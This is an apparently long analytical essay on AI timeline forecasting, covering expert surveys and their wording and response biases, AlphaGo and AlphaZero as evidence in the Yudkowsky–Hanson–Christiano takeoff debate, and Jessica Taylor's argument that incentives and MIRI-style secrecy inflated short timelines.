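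In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) tested these steps on a 2023 repeat of the survey. A curve with two adjustable numbers often can't pass through three points. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such errors made little difference to the combined forecast. Replacing the average with the median made a large difference, moving the dates for low probabilities later and the dates for high probabilities earlier. Adamczewski was unsure which method was better. The average preserves the views of a minority that might be right, while the median is closer to what a typical researcher thinks.

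### Every task or every occupation

A smaller group of respondents were instead asked when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122.

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. HLMI should therefore arrive at the same time as full automation or later, but the forecast put it 77 years earlier. AI Impacts' medians, which do not depend on fitted curves, show the same reversal:

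| Milestone | Years until a 10% / 50% / 90% chance | Chance within 10 / 20 years | Chance within a longer period |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15 / 40 / 100 | 1% / 10% | 30% in 40 years |
| Automation of AI research jobs | 25 / 50 / 100 | 0% / 1% | 10% in 50 years |
| Full automation of labour | 50 / 90 / 200 | 0% / 0.01% | 3% in 50 years |

At twenty years, the median probability of HLMI is a thousand times that of full automation.

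The table also shows that forecasts depended on whether people were asked for a year or a probability. People asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing typically said in 40 years. Those asked for its probability within 40 years typically said 30%, though consistent answers would have been 50%. Asking for probabilities also produced later forecasts for most of the tasks and occupations, and AI Impacts had seen the same effect when it tested questions on online workers. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in forecasting research on which form is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

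AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have held similar opinions, and the questions themselves must have caused most of the difference. Grace and colleagues defended expert forecasts partly on the ground that combining many predictions improves accuracy, but averaging cancels only the errors that differ from person to person. If a question's wording shifts everyone's answer in the same direction, surveying more people won't remove the shift. When AI Impacts repeated the survey, the gap was 104 years in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

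The exact figure of 122 years is less reliable than the existence of the gap. Respondents who gave probabilities for full automation did so for at most 50 years ahead, and their median probability at 50 years was 3%. Their curves beyond that point are extrapolated. A former AI Impacts employee made this point in a LessWrong post, *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, and added that the curves rest on the assumption that everyone thinks full automation will happen eventually.

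### What might explain the gap

In *Do AI Experts Exist?*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2017) tried to make sense of the two answers. He suggested that some jobs might survive because the law protects them, like those of petrol pump attendants in New Jersey, but doubted that machine learning researchers would think of such cases. He suspected instead that they told funders AI was achievable and told voters that their jobs were safe. This left him less confident in any forecast of human-level AI, and he widened his 90% interval from 10–300 years to about 8–400.

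The former AI Impacts employee considered several innocent explanations. The HLMI questions included the assumption that nothing seriously disrupted science, and the questions about occupations did not. Respondents may have pictured employers actually replacing their workers, although their instructions were to consider only what was feasible. Or they may have taken "task" to mean something narrow and well specified, or something purely mental, and thought that a whole job required more.

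The employee favoured an explanation based on the meaning of "task". The survey's examples could have encouraged a narrow reading of the word, because some respondents estimated dates for particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, before the question about full automation, while others estimated dates for narrower feats such as folding laundry. If this explanation is right, the two groups answered questions of different difficulty, and the later date is not simply a mistake. It may even be the better guide for people worried about losing control of AI, since most of them wouldn't call a machine AGI if it couldn't do AI research.

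Scott Alexander discussed the survey on his blog Slate Star Codex in June 2017 and noticed that researchers expected their own job to be the last of the listed occupations to be automated. He wondered whether they saw its difficulties because they dealt with them every day, while writing a bestseller seemed simple from a distance. Hanson gave the same psychological reason for asking his question about past progress.

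In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander took a less charitable view. He compared the respondents to people in a 2010 poll who were more willing to let "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". Wording can sway people who form an opinion on the spot, but not those with firm convictions. Many researchers had spent their careers on computer vision or robot arms and might never have considered when machines would do everything. The survey offers some support for this, as a third of respondents said they had thought little or very little about when HLMI would arrive. But 39% said they had thought about it a lot or a great deal, and AI Impacts could check whether the wording affected them less.

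### Respondents from Asia and North America

Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. The gap between China (28 years) and the United States (76 years) was about as large. The gap also appeared in the answers about full automation (104 years versus 169), so it does not come from one group reading the word "task" differently.

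Grace and colleagues did not explain the difference. Many of the respondents from Asia were studying or working elsewhere, so what researchers in Asian laboratories knew cannot fully explain it. Expertise did not explain it either, because neither seniority nor citation count predicted when a respondent expected HLMI.

A 2018 survey makes the regional gap harder to interpret. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, recorded where respondents lived instead of where they had studied. They estimated that residents of North America expected each of the five milestones earlier than residents of Asia did. They did not test that difference directly, and it may be chance. But anyone adjusting the 2016 forecast by region would need to know whether education, residence or something else caused the gap.

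### Etzioni's poll

While Grace and colleagues were preparing their survey, Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, ran a much simpler one to challenge the figures in Bostrom's book. In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent it on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had elected for sustained contributions to the field. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

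AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. Respondents apparently had to choose one of four answers:

| Answer | Share of replies | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. That September, he concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that few of the people who should know believed AI was a threat to humanity.

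Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine in November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Dafoe was one of Grace's co-authors on the 2016 survey, and Russell had answered Etzioni's poll. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years", and objected to seeing his answer counted as a sign that he was not worried. Müller and Bostrom had asked about danger, which Etzioni had not, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who answered their survey saw at least a 15% chance that HLMI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that nobody would ignore climate change just because its worst effects were more than 25 years away.

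They also argued that the poll agreed with Bostrom's figures. The medians from his most-cited group confirm that it could. That group gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. Joining those points with a straight line gives the chance by 2041, 25 years after Etzioni's poll:

10% + 40% × (17 ÷ 26) ≈ 36%.

Someone with these beliefs would still have chosen "more than 25 years", because Etzioni asked for a date rather than a probability and because superintelligence should come later than HLMI. A person who expected superintelligence in 2045 would also have given the same answer as one who expected it in 3000.

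Dafoe and Russell went slightly too far in calling the two surveys "entirely consistent". The poll was too coarse to contradict Bostrom's dates or do much to confirm them. The answer "never", which a quarter of the fellows chose, is also ambiguous, since it could come from someone who thought superintelligence impossible or someone who gave it a 40% chance. Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni's headline could equally have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. That would have misread the poll too, because anyone who thought superintelligence merely likely would also have picked a time period.

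Etzioni apologised for quoting a fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that people should judge claims about AI risk by data, and said his poll had provided some.

### Who answers and how they are asked

Many people in this debate worried most about the self-selection of optimists. The best measure of this effect from these years is the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. They approached randomly chosen people at two general AI conferences, ICML and IJCAI, and at a conference on human-level AI that included the annual AGI meeting, and received 164 complete replies.

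One survey avoided terms like AGI and asked when AI could do a given share of the tasks people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave an even chance of reaching 50% of tasks in 10 years, 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. Going from 90% to 99% takes half of those 50 years, which helps explain why the survey that asked about "every task" produced later dates than Müller and Bostrom's.

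People at the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates for all five milestones, and were also more certain of them. For a single system that could do 99% of tasks, the statistical model implies that their waiting time was e^−0.774, or about 46%, of the time given at the other two conferences. Self-selection can therefore roughly halve a forecast. Changes in the question can have an effect of similar size:

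| Comparison | Survey | Longer wait ÷ shorter wait |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations or all tasks | 2016 | 2.7 (122 ÷ 45 years) |
| Undergraduate study in North America or Asia | 2016 | 2.5 (74 ÷ 30 years) |
| General conferences or human-level AI conference | 2018 | about 2.2 |
| Asking for probabilities or for years | 2016 | about 1.4 |

The last two ratios come from statistical models that allow for some other differences between respondents.

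Surveyors can reduce bias from the choice of respondents more than bias from the wording of questions. They can define a population, such as everyone who published at a certain conference, and sample it at random. Grace and colleagues came close to this, and the typical researcher in their survey was less likely to be an AGI enthusiast than many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents. Another survey from that period, by Toby Walsh, supports their result. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that Walsh's two expert groups gave median dates of 2065 and 2061 for HLMI, close to the 2061 in Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey. Walsh's third group, readers of an online article about a poker program, gave 2039.

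Silence from most of the sample is still a problem. Those who answered the 2016 survey had fewer citations than those who did not, and less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). This matters little if citations and seniority do not affect the dates, but non-respondents may differ in ways nobody measured. Suppose they gave HLMI an average chance of 20% by 2061 instead of 50%. The average for all 1,634 researchers would then be

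0.215 × 50% + 0.785 × 20% ≈ 26%.

The wording can also affect who answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions because he thought they assumed that AI was an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected to questions about risk, but if enough people like him decline, the estimates of dates will change too.

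Surveyors can choose respondents at random, but they have no equivalent method for choosing how to word a question. "Every task" and "every occupation" are both reasonable descriptions of human-level AI, and the answers don't show which wording produces the better forecast.

### What a reader may still infer

In 2017 Alexander concluded that the survey still conveyed some information, because it showed how unsure researchers were. He had often heard that no serious AI researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050. The survey refuted that claim regardless of its wording and response rate, because a few counterexamples are enough. He also wrote that a few dozen researchers were 100% certain of human-level AI by 2050. This is less secure, because a curve fitted to a respondent's answers can approach 100% when the respondent said only 90%.

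He also misread the combined forecast. He wrote that half of the experts gave at least a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years, but the 10% was an average, and the medians show that fewer than half did. He then multiplied that half by the 40% who, by his estimate, thought the argument for an intelligence explosion more likely right than wrong, and by the 70% who thought Russell's argument about risk pointed to an important problem. From this he roughly estimated that 14% of researchers accepted all three views. The true share is probably lower if the three views are unrelated, though he noted that he lacked the individual answers needed to check this.

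For a funder with Karnofsky's threshold of a 10% chance within twenty years, the choice between the average and the median determines whether the forecasts for full automation qualify. The average forecast reaches 10% in that time, while the median is far below it. For HLMI, both the average and the median reach 10%. A funder could therefore cite the survey as evidence that the threshold was met, but would have to defend either relying on the HLMI question, which asked about tasks, or giving weight to a confident minority by using the average. The survey did not ask about transformative AI, the easier milestone that Karnofsky had in mind.

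Some evidence suggests that researchers revise their answers as AI improves. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which respondents gave an even chance of an AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034. The date in Grace and colleagues' paper on their 2016 survey was 2049, though *Forecasting AI Progress* quotes it as 2059. Progress in language models may have caused the change, but only 27 people answered that question in 2016, so chance could account for some of it.

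The surveys are therefore decent evidence of how researchers answer a particular question. They rule out the claim that the field had agreed on either a near or a distant date, but they are poor evidence for any single year. More than half of the respondents in 2016 thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, so many had probably never compared their reasons with those of colleagues who had very different expectations.

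### A survey that could settle more

A better survey would separate the effect of who is asked from the effect of how the question is worded. It could draw random samples from general AI conferences and from AGI meetings, assign the wordings at random within each group, and pay enough to get answers from most of those invited. If the gap between answers to the two wordings were smaller among people who had thought hard about the subject, that would support Alexander's explanation. If the gap were the same, the two wordings probably mean different things even to careful readers.

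The same people should then answer both questions, as the former AI Impacts employee suggested, and see the curve their answers imply, which nobody did in 2016. Respondents who had put HLMI decades before full automation could then correct one of the dates or explain why both were right. If most moved full automation earlier, the 45-year figure would look like their considered view, but if most moved HLMI later, it would look like an effect of the word "task".

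This would show what researchers believe, but not whether they can predict accurately. To test that, the survey also needs questions whose answers will be known within a few years, so that the surveyors can compare the long-range dates given by good forecasters with those given by bad ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues included four such questions, on subjects such as self-driving cars and the video game Dota 2. Of the 157 experts who completed their survey, 41 gave a probability of 0% or 100% to at least one of those events.

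## What AlphaGo and AlphaZero showed

Unlike the surveys, Go gave forecasters predictions about AI that could be tested within a few years. In Go, two players place stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. The board has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many for a program to search. Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion a decade before many experts thought possible. People in the timelines debate disagreed about how surprising this was and whether it should change forecasts of when AGI would arrive.

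### Three programs

AlphaGo used neural networks to guide a search. One network proposed good moves, another estimated who was ahead, and the search followed the most promising lines. The networks learned first from games between people and then from games that AlphaGo played against itself. In October 2015, AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the three-time European champion. Fan won two of five informal games with less time per move, a result that press reports often left out but Brundage included in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*.

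AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers* says that its writer, a self-described optimist, had guessed AlphaGo would win one or two games. In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player.

DeepMind then stopped using human games for training. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing itself, using one network instead of two. AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

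| Program | Learned from | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (October 2015 to March 2016) | Human games, then self-play | Hundreds of thousands of games against itself | 5–0 against Fan Hui, 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | Self-play only | Three days to pass human level | Went on to win 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke Jie |
| AlphaZero (December 2017) | Self-play only, in each of three games | A matter of hours for chess | Beat Stockfish, one of the best chess programs |

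### Why Bostrom's decade took four years

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the best Go programs of 2012 at 6 dan, the level of a very strong amateur. He wrote that they were improving by about one dan a year and at this rate "might beat the human world champion in about a decade". MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, which summarises a 2013 report by Grace, says that Go programs had improved at about the same rate for three decades, gaining about one stone (roughly one amateur rank) a year.

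Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, describes a ladder of ranks that runs up to 7 dan for amateurs and then through at least nine professional ranks. A program at 6 dan therefore had to climb

1 + 9 = 10

ranks to reach the top. At one a year, it would get there in 2022. Bostrom may not have counted this way, but the result matches his decade. AlphaGo beat Lee six years before that date and Ke Jie five years before it.

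The ranking system could explain the error, because the top ranks are closer together than the lower ones. If three professional ranks are worth one amateur rank, the distance is 1 + 9/3 = 4 amateur ranks, and the same rate of progress gives 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee.

This makes the trend look better than it was. If programs had kept gaining a dan a year, the best would have been three or four ranks stronger by January 2016, but Brundage reports that progress had slowed in those years. That month an experimental version of Zen, one of the strongest programs, briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. Bostrom's forecast was too late even though the programs he was extrapolating from had improved more slowly than he assumed. AlphaGo was a new project with far more money and people behind it, and no one could have predicted it from the ranks of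 older programs.

Other forecasters had come closer. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage scored as one year off. In early 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had led work on a near-perfect poker program, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, was the best-known pessimist and had expected it to take about another decade. Brundage knew of no rigorous poll of experts, so whether AlphaGo arrived ten years early depends on which forecast one uses.

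### Hardware, data and effort

Brundage published his analysis just before the match in Seoul. He thought people should be somewhat less surprised by the victory over Fan, given the resources DeepMind had used.

The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs, the graphics chips that run neural networks quickly. The smallest version that DeepMind tested had 48 processors and one GPU. Their ratings ran from about 2200 to well over 3000 on the Elo scale, which turns the gap between two players into an expected score. A player rated *d* points below an opponent should score

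1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

With a gap of 800 points, the large version should have beaten the small one in about 99 games out of 100, though both used the same methods. That gap covers the range from amateur to professional.

The small version was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest Zen. Most of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs therefore came with the extra machines. At Bostrom's rate of a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, a 280-fold increase in computing power takes

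6.7 × log₁₀(280) ≈ 16 years.

By this rough measure, DeepMind immediately bought what a project with a fixed budget would have waited sixteen years to get. It also had 15 to 20 people working on the problem, compared with one or two in Facebook's rival program, and it used a large collection of human games.

Brundage gave no figure for how much of the surprise this removed. He thought AlphaGo would probably still beat earlier programs on equal hardware, though by much less. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo's networks beat every existing program even without any search, which suggests that the methods mattered too. AlphaGo was also able to benefit from 280 GPUs partly because of its software, and nobody had shown that Crazy Stone would have gained as much from them.

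More hardware also helps less than it seems to. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) points out that in DeepMind's tests, exponential growth in computing power raised AlphaGo's rating only about linearly, or more slowly. If 280 times as many GPUs added 800 points, adding another 800 would take at least 280² ≈ 78,000 times as many GPUs as the smallest version used, so further large gains would have to come from better methods.

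Brundage made his own forecast by extending the relationship between computing power and rating to the longer thinking time allowed in Seoul. He estimated AlphaGo's rating at about 3500, close to Lee's, before counting any improvement in the software. He gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning the match, and it won.

He also named two results that would raise his opinion of the methods: learning from self-play alone, and superhuman play by similar networks in other games. Nineteen months later AlphaGo Zero achieved the first, and AlphaZero achieved the second soon after. His discount for human data no longer applied to either program, but his discount for hardware still did. AlphaGo Zero played on only four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), but DeepMind needed far more computing power to generate the games it learned from.

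### No verdict from AI Impacts

AI Impacts, which measured a jump in progress by how many years of earlier progress it equaled, wanted to know whether Go had seen one. In a list of suggested projects quoted in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, it called Go "particularly important" and asked for a measure adjusted for hardware. But the completed case studies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in April 2020, do not include Go. The two AI trends they cover are chess and image recognition, and neither contains a jump of more than ten years. Grace (2020) remarked in *Discontinuous progress in history* that two "isn't very many".

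It would have been hard to settle whether AlphaGo was a substantial jump, because the answer depends on which earlier rate of progress is used. In January 2016 the best rival program was at 7 dan, three amateur ranks below the top if a professional rank is worth a third of an amateur one. At Bostrom's rate of one amateur rank a year, AlphaGo was roughly three years ahead of the trend. At the slower pace since 2012, about one rank every four years, it was roughly twelve years ahead. AI Impacts required more than ten years for a substantial jump, so AlphaGo qualifies only at the slower pace, and any adjustment for hardware would reduce the twelve years.

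AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers the separate claim that AlphaZero was a jump in the ability to play many games with one system. AI Impacts had not checked this and did not know whether anyone had tried hard to build such a system before. If AlphaZero turned out to be a substantial jump on a measure that people had been working to improve, AI Impacts would expect more jumps around AGI. Without that evidence, it saw no reason to expect jumps more often in AI than in other technologies, where they were rare.

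AlphaZero's strength at chess can't show whether AI progress comes in large jumps, because chess no longer had room for one. A blog post from CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, put Stockfish's rating at around 3400 and AlphaZero's at perhaps 3500. Chess programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, so AlphaZero was about two years ahead of the trend. The post also cites an estimate that perfect play would rate about 3600, which would have been only four years ahead. AlphaZero was new in how it learned, since it needed only hours of practice and no human games.

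### What Yudkowsky thought Go had settled

Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued since 2008 about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. They called such an event "foom". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view that it could happen.

As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson thought AI would need a great deal of knowledge about each field, which would keep any one system from improving quickly in many fields at once. People had built up such knowledge about Go over centuries, but DeepMind's program got better when DeepMind stopped using that knowledge.

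Yudkowsky also thought Hanson's view implied that no laboratory could get far ahead, because each application would need specialised parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero had a simpler design. If others could not copy it, he thought the reason was Google's chips, DeepMind's skill with ideas that were already public, or both.

His last reason was how quickly Go programs had improved. In two years, they had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind was losing interest in the contest. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that AI would improve very fast once it could improve itself. AlphaGo had not improved its own design, so fast gains evidently did not require self-improvement.

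He accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is unusually convenient. The rules are exact, the program sees the whole board, and it can play itself as often as it likes. There is no comparable way to simulate running a company. Yudkowsky replied that people had also had the exact rules and had still needed centuries to learn to play well. If Hanson now meant to rely on how messy the real world is, Yudkowsky wanted him to write that assumption down so that people could watch for evidence against it.

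The "two years" figure depends on where one starts counting. Grace found that Go programs had passed the level of human beginners by 1987 but did not reach superhuman play until 2017, so they took at least thirty years to cross the full range of human ability. They crossed the top of that range much faster, with nineteen months between the victories over Fan and Ke.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered that he doubted a small system could race ahead of everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy, though he had never doubted that one system could do so in a single field. He considered AlphaGo Zero an admirable addition to computer science's many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He expected people to find more such tools, and saw no reason to think this was the last, or close to the last, that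 AGI would need.

Hanson agreed that the design of a simple tool can matter a lot. But he argued that programmers solve most real problems with complicated combinations of tools, and that their main difficulty is usually managing the complexity. After earlier Go results, he had made his usual point on Overcoming Bias that large individual innovations are rare.

One reader objected that Hanson was treating AlphaGo Zero as no evidence at all. Earlier game programs had combined many hand-built parts, the reader argued, and AlphaGo Zero replaced several of them with one learning method. Hanson replied that he did count it as evidence, but as the difference between having *N* tools and having *N* + 1.

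The importance of that difference depends on how many tools are missing. In a hypothetical case where AGI needs five more, finding one completes 20% of the work, compared with 0.2% if it needs five hundred. AlphaGo Zero did not show how many were missing, so Hanson could admire it and still write that AGI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

He did accept another reader's description of two findings that would count against his view: a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and much the same throughout, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. A single program could only start such a record, but its successors have since added to it. Hassabis describes AlphaProof, which learned to prove mathematical statements, as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. It combined language models with AlphaZero's learning and search,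 and with a companion system it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a computer can check a formal proof as exactly as it can score a game of Go, so AlphaProof does not show how well the method works when there is no way to check the answers.

### Christiano's explanation

Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky on different grounds. In a 2021 written discussion with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, he told Yudkowsky, "I still feel like you are overestimating how big a jump alphago is". He attributed the fast progress in Go to how little anyone had invested in it before. He expected smoother progress where many well-funded groups compete for something valuable, because rivals will already have made most of the easy improvements.

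Brundage's figures fit this well. A team of 15 to 20 with 280 GPUs entered a field of very small projects, and the record for playing strength rose. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's reply. He thought AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI. Its ingredients had accumulated gradually, but a graph of playing strength would not have shown this. He feared that the last ingredient of AGI might cause a similar break from the trend.

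Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about fields with heavy investment. Go was not such a field before AlphaGo, so the result can't show which of them was right. Issawiki suggests that DeepMind's development process would be better evidence, including how many designs the team tried and how good the second-best one was. Steady improvement across versions as the team grew would support Christiano, while a sudden leap between two versions with similar resources would support Yudkowsky.

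### What each would have predicted

All three explained the result after it happened, and it is harder to say what they would have predicted. Yudkowsky, who had lost his bet against AlphaGo, wrote that he would not have predicted the result, "because reality held a more extreme position than I did". He took this as evidence that his position had been too close to Hanson's. It is also evidence that his theory gave him no special ability to tell when progress would be fast.

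Hanson's general view suggested that Go programs would improve in small steps and continue to rely on human knowledge of the game. The second prediction was wrong for AlphaGo Zero, which somewhat weakens his view, although his claims about AGI do not depend on Go. Christiano's view implies that a large new investment in a neglected game should produce a large gain. That matches what happened, but someone applying his view in 2014 would also have had to foresee DeepMind's investment.

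### The date of AGI or the speed near it

Champion-level Go took four years instead of the ten Bostrom had forecast, or 40% of the time, but there is no good reason to apply that ratio to AGI. Extending the trend had worked almost perfectly for chess, and neither game contains most of what people do at work. A reader who took the Go error as typical might have changed their timeline a great deal. In 2014 the most-cited researchers in the Müller and Bostrom survey gave even odds of HLMI by 2050, 36 years away, and 40% of that is about 14 years, which would move the date to 2028.

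MIRI's staff reported the clearest change in timelines in 2017, but AlphaGo was only one of their reasons, and nobody can tell how much it contributed. Neither Yudkowsky's essay on AlphaGo Zero nor Hanson's reply contains a new date for AGI. Karnofsky published his ten percent estimate two months after the match in Seoul, but he relied mainly on his advisers' list of open problems. The survey by Grace and colleagues also came after the match, so it can't show whether researchers expected HLMI sooner than they had before the match.

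Most of the argument was about how quickly AI would pass human level, not when it would get there. Brundage thought AlphaGo suggested that human ability covers a fairly small part of the range of possible skill. He had seen the same pattern in Atari games, where programs roughly matched people only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. If that holds for other skills, a system that is clearly worse than the experts may be only a year or two from beating them, and people will have less warning than they expect. Yudkowsky used Go to make a similar point in his fire alarm essay, published the same month as his essay on AlphaGo Zero.

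Yudkowsky's later view is less one-sided than his 2017 essay. He wrote that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity general systems needed and how fast they improved with more computing power. He still thought events had gone further in his direction than he had argued. But if developers can reach or pass human ability just by making systems larger, AI may get there before it can redesign itself. He therefore found it more plausible than before that AI would stay for a while above human ability but short of superintelligence.

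## Whether incentives inflated short timelines

By 2019, MIRI and Karnofsky had both come to take more seriously the possibility that advanced AI would arrive soon, and neither had published all their reasons. In July of that year Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in a LessWrong post called *The AI Timelines Scam* that people in and around AI gained by saying that AGI was near, and that this had made estimates too short. Milan_Griffes (2019) linked to the post on the EA Forum, but nearly all of the debate took place on LessWrong. Taylor had good grounds for saying that the pressure existed, but much less evidence of how far it had moved anyone's estimate.

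### Taylor's argument

Taylor began with an unnamed AI organisation that claimed AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, and that many of its reasons had to stay secret because they would help other people build AGI sooner. A colleague called this a very good lie, since nobody could disprove it, and Taylor thought he had immediately reached the most likely conclusion.

She then said that people might name early dates because funders pay more for a project that could succeed soon, so optimistic leaders raise more money. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. By her account, the project received €1.3 billion from the European Union, although many people had dismissed it by 2013.

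Fear of a rival can also bring in money. In 1982 the Japanese government started the Fifth Generation project, which was meant to produce AI by running logic programs on many processors at once. American companies responded by forming a research consortium in Texas, and the US Defense Department began a large programme. Ten years later the *New York Times* reported that the Japanese project was fizzling out, and that some American computer scientists privately admitted their colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to get more government funding. Taylor heard people make a similar argument in conversations about AI risk, saying that DeepMind or China would build AGI carelessly, so "we" had to build it first and discuss strategy in private.

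Her third point was that the field sidelined its critics. After Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in 1965, colleagues at MIT avoided being seen at lunch with him. In 2018 Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of deep learning, wrote on Twitter that Bengio now agreed with things Marcus had been saying for years. Several researchers replied that Marcus had no solution of his own, or that he should have submitted papers to conferences instead of writing for the *New Yorker*. Taylor argued that if critics have to propose a better route to AI before anyone will listen, the public hears only from people who think they have one.

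Secrecy made all this hard to correct. Taylor wrote that a well-regarded person in AI risk had discouraged her from publishing technical arguments about timelines, because getting people to think about them might speed up AI development.

She accepted that deep learning was a major advance and that systems narrower than AGI might change the world within 20 years. She was not certain that AGI itself would take longer than that, and thought it possible, though unlikely, that some researchers had private evidence that it would arrive sooner. She did not think most people involved were consciously lying. But she concluded that people were "being duped into believing a lie", and cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives said they expected AGI within ten years.

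### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

Many readers would have thought of MIRI when they read about the unnamed organisation. Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, according to her 2021 account, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. Eight months before her post about timelines, MIRI had announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

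Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained the policy in MIRI's *2018 update* (2018). MIRI was looking for concepts clear enough for people to think about alignment without talking nonsense, and he could not predict what else those concepts might make possible. An idea like interval arithmetic is safe to publish. It calculates with upper and lower bounds to show how large an error could be, but it doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory doesn't classify photographs, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. A similar insight might help developers build AGI before anyone could control it.

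Soares also had practical reasons. Researchers said they thought more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where they did not have to consider whether each idea was safe to share. MIRI was also in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time. He expected substantial drawbacks, including less feedback, more difficulty recruiting, and donors who could not tell whether the work deserved support.

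This fits Taylor's description in that Soares wrote that he was trying to convey what he believed "but not necessarily why". It otherwise fits badly, because MIRI described short timelines as "at least plausible" and reported significant disagreement about them among its staff. That is a much weaker claim than that AGI will probably come within 20 years. Taylor may have been reporting something she heard in private, or another organisation's view.

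Soares's main worry about publication also applied less if deep learning was already close to AGI, because he reasoned that MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence how people built it. He kept the secrecy policy partly because AGI might be far away. MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of its drawbacks, and one thing that had changed was that money was less scarce. An organisation using secrecy to attract donors would have had more reason to try it when it was short of funds.

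MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) said that the policy covered its research overall. It also reported that recruitment was going well and that MIRI would most likely make six to eight hires by the end of 2019. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a representative said that MIRI published no exhaustive list of its outputs and spending because it wanted the freedom to try several unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one in full, and not because some of its research was closed. MIRI looked for donors who accepted this. Someone who shares Taylor's suspicions could fairly answer that this asks donors for the same kind of trust.

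Taylor later wrote that she and other researchers had been told not to ask each other what they were working on. One reader thought it made no sense to keep secrets from colleagues who understood the danger. Another replied that armies and well-run companies routinely limit information to those who need it, because even trustworthy people sometimes make mistakes. Such limits may be good security, but they also mean fewer people inside an organisation can check the reasoning behind its forecasts.

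### Lies, biases and the word "scam"

Alexander objected to the title. He thought Taylor was using "scam" and "lie" for honest reports of unconsciously biased reasoning. He expected that she would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was probably biased like everyone else. Taylor answered that she did not know how aware the fraudster Bernie Madoff was that he was lying, but she did know that he ran a pyramid scheme. In her view, the effects on people who are misled are the same whether or not anyone intends them.

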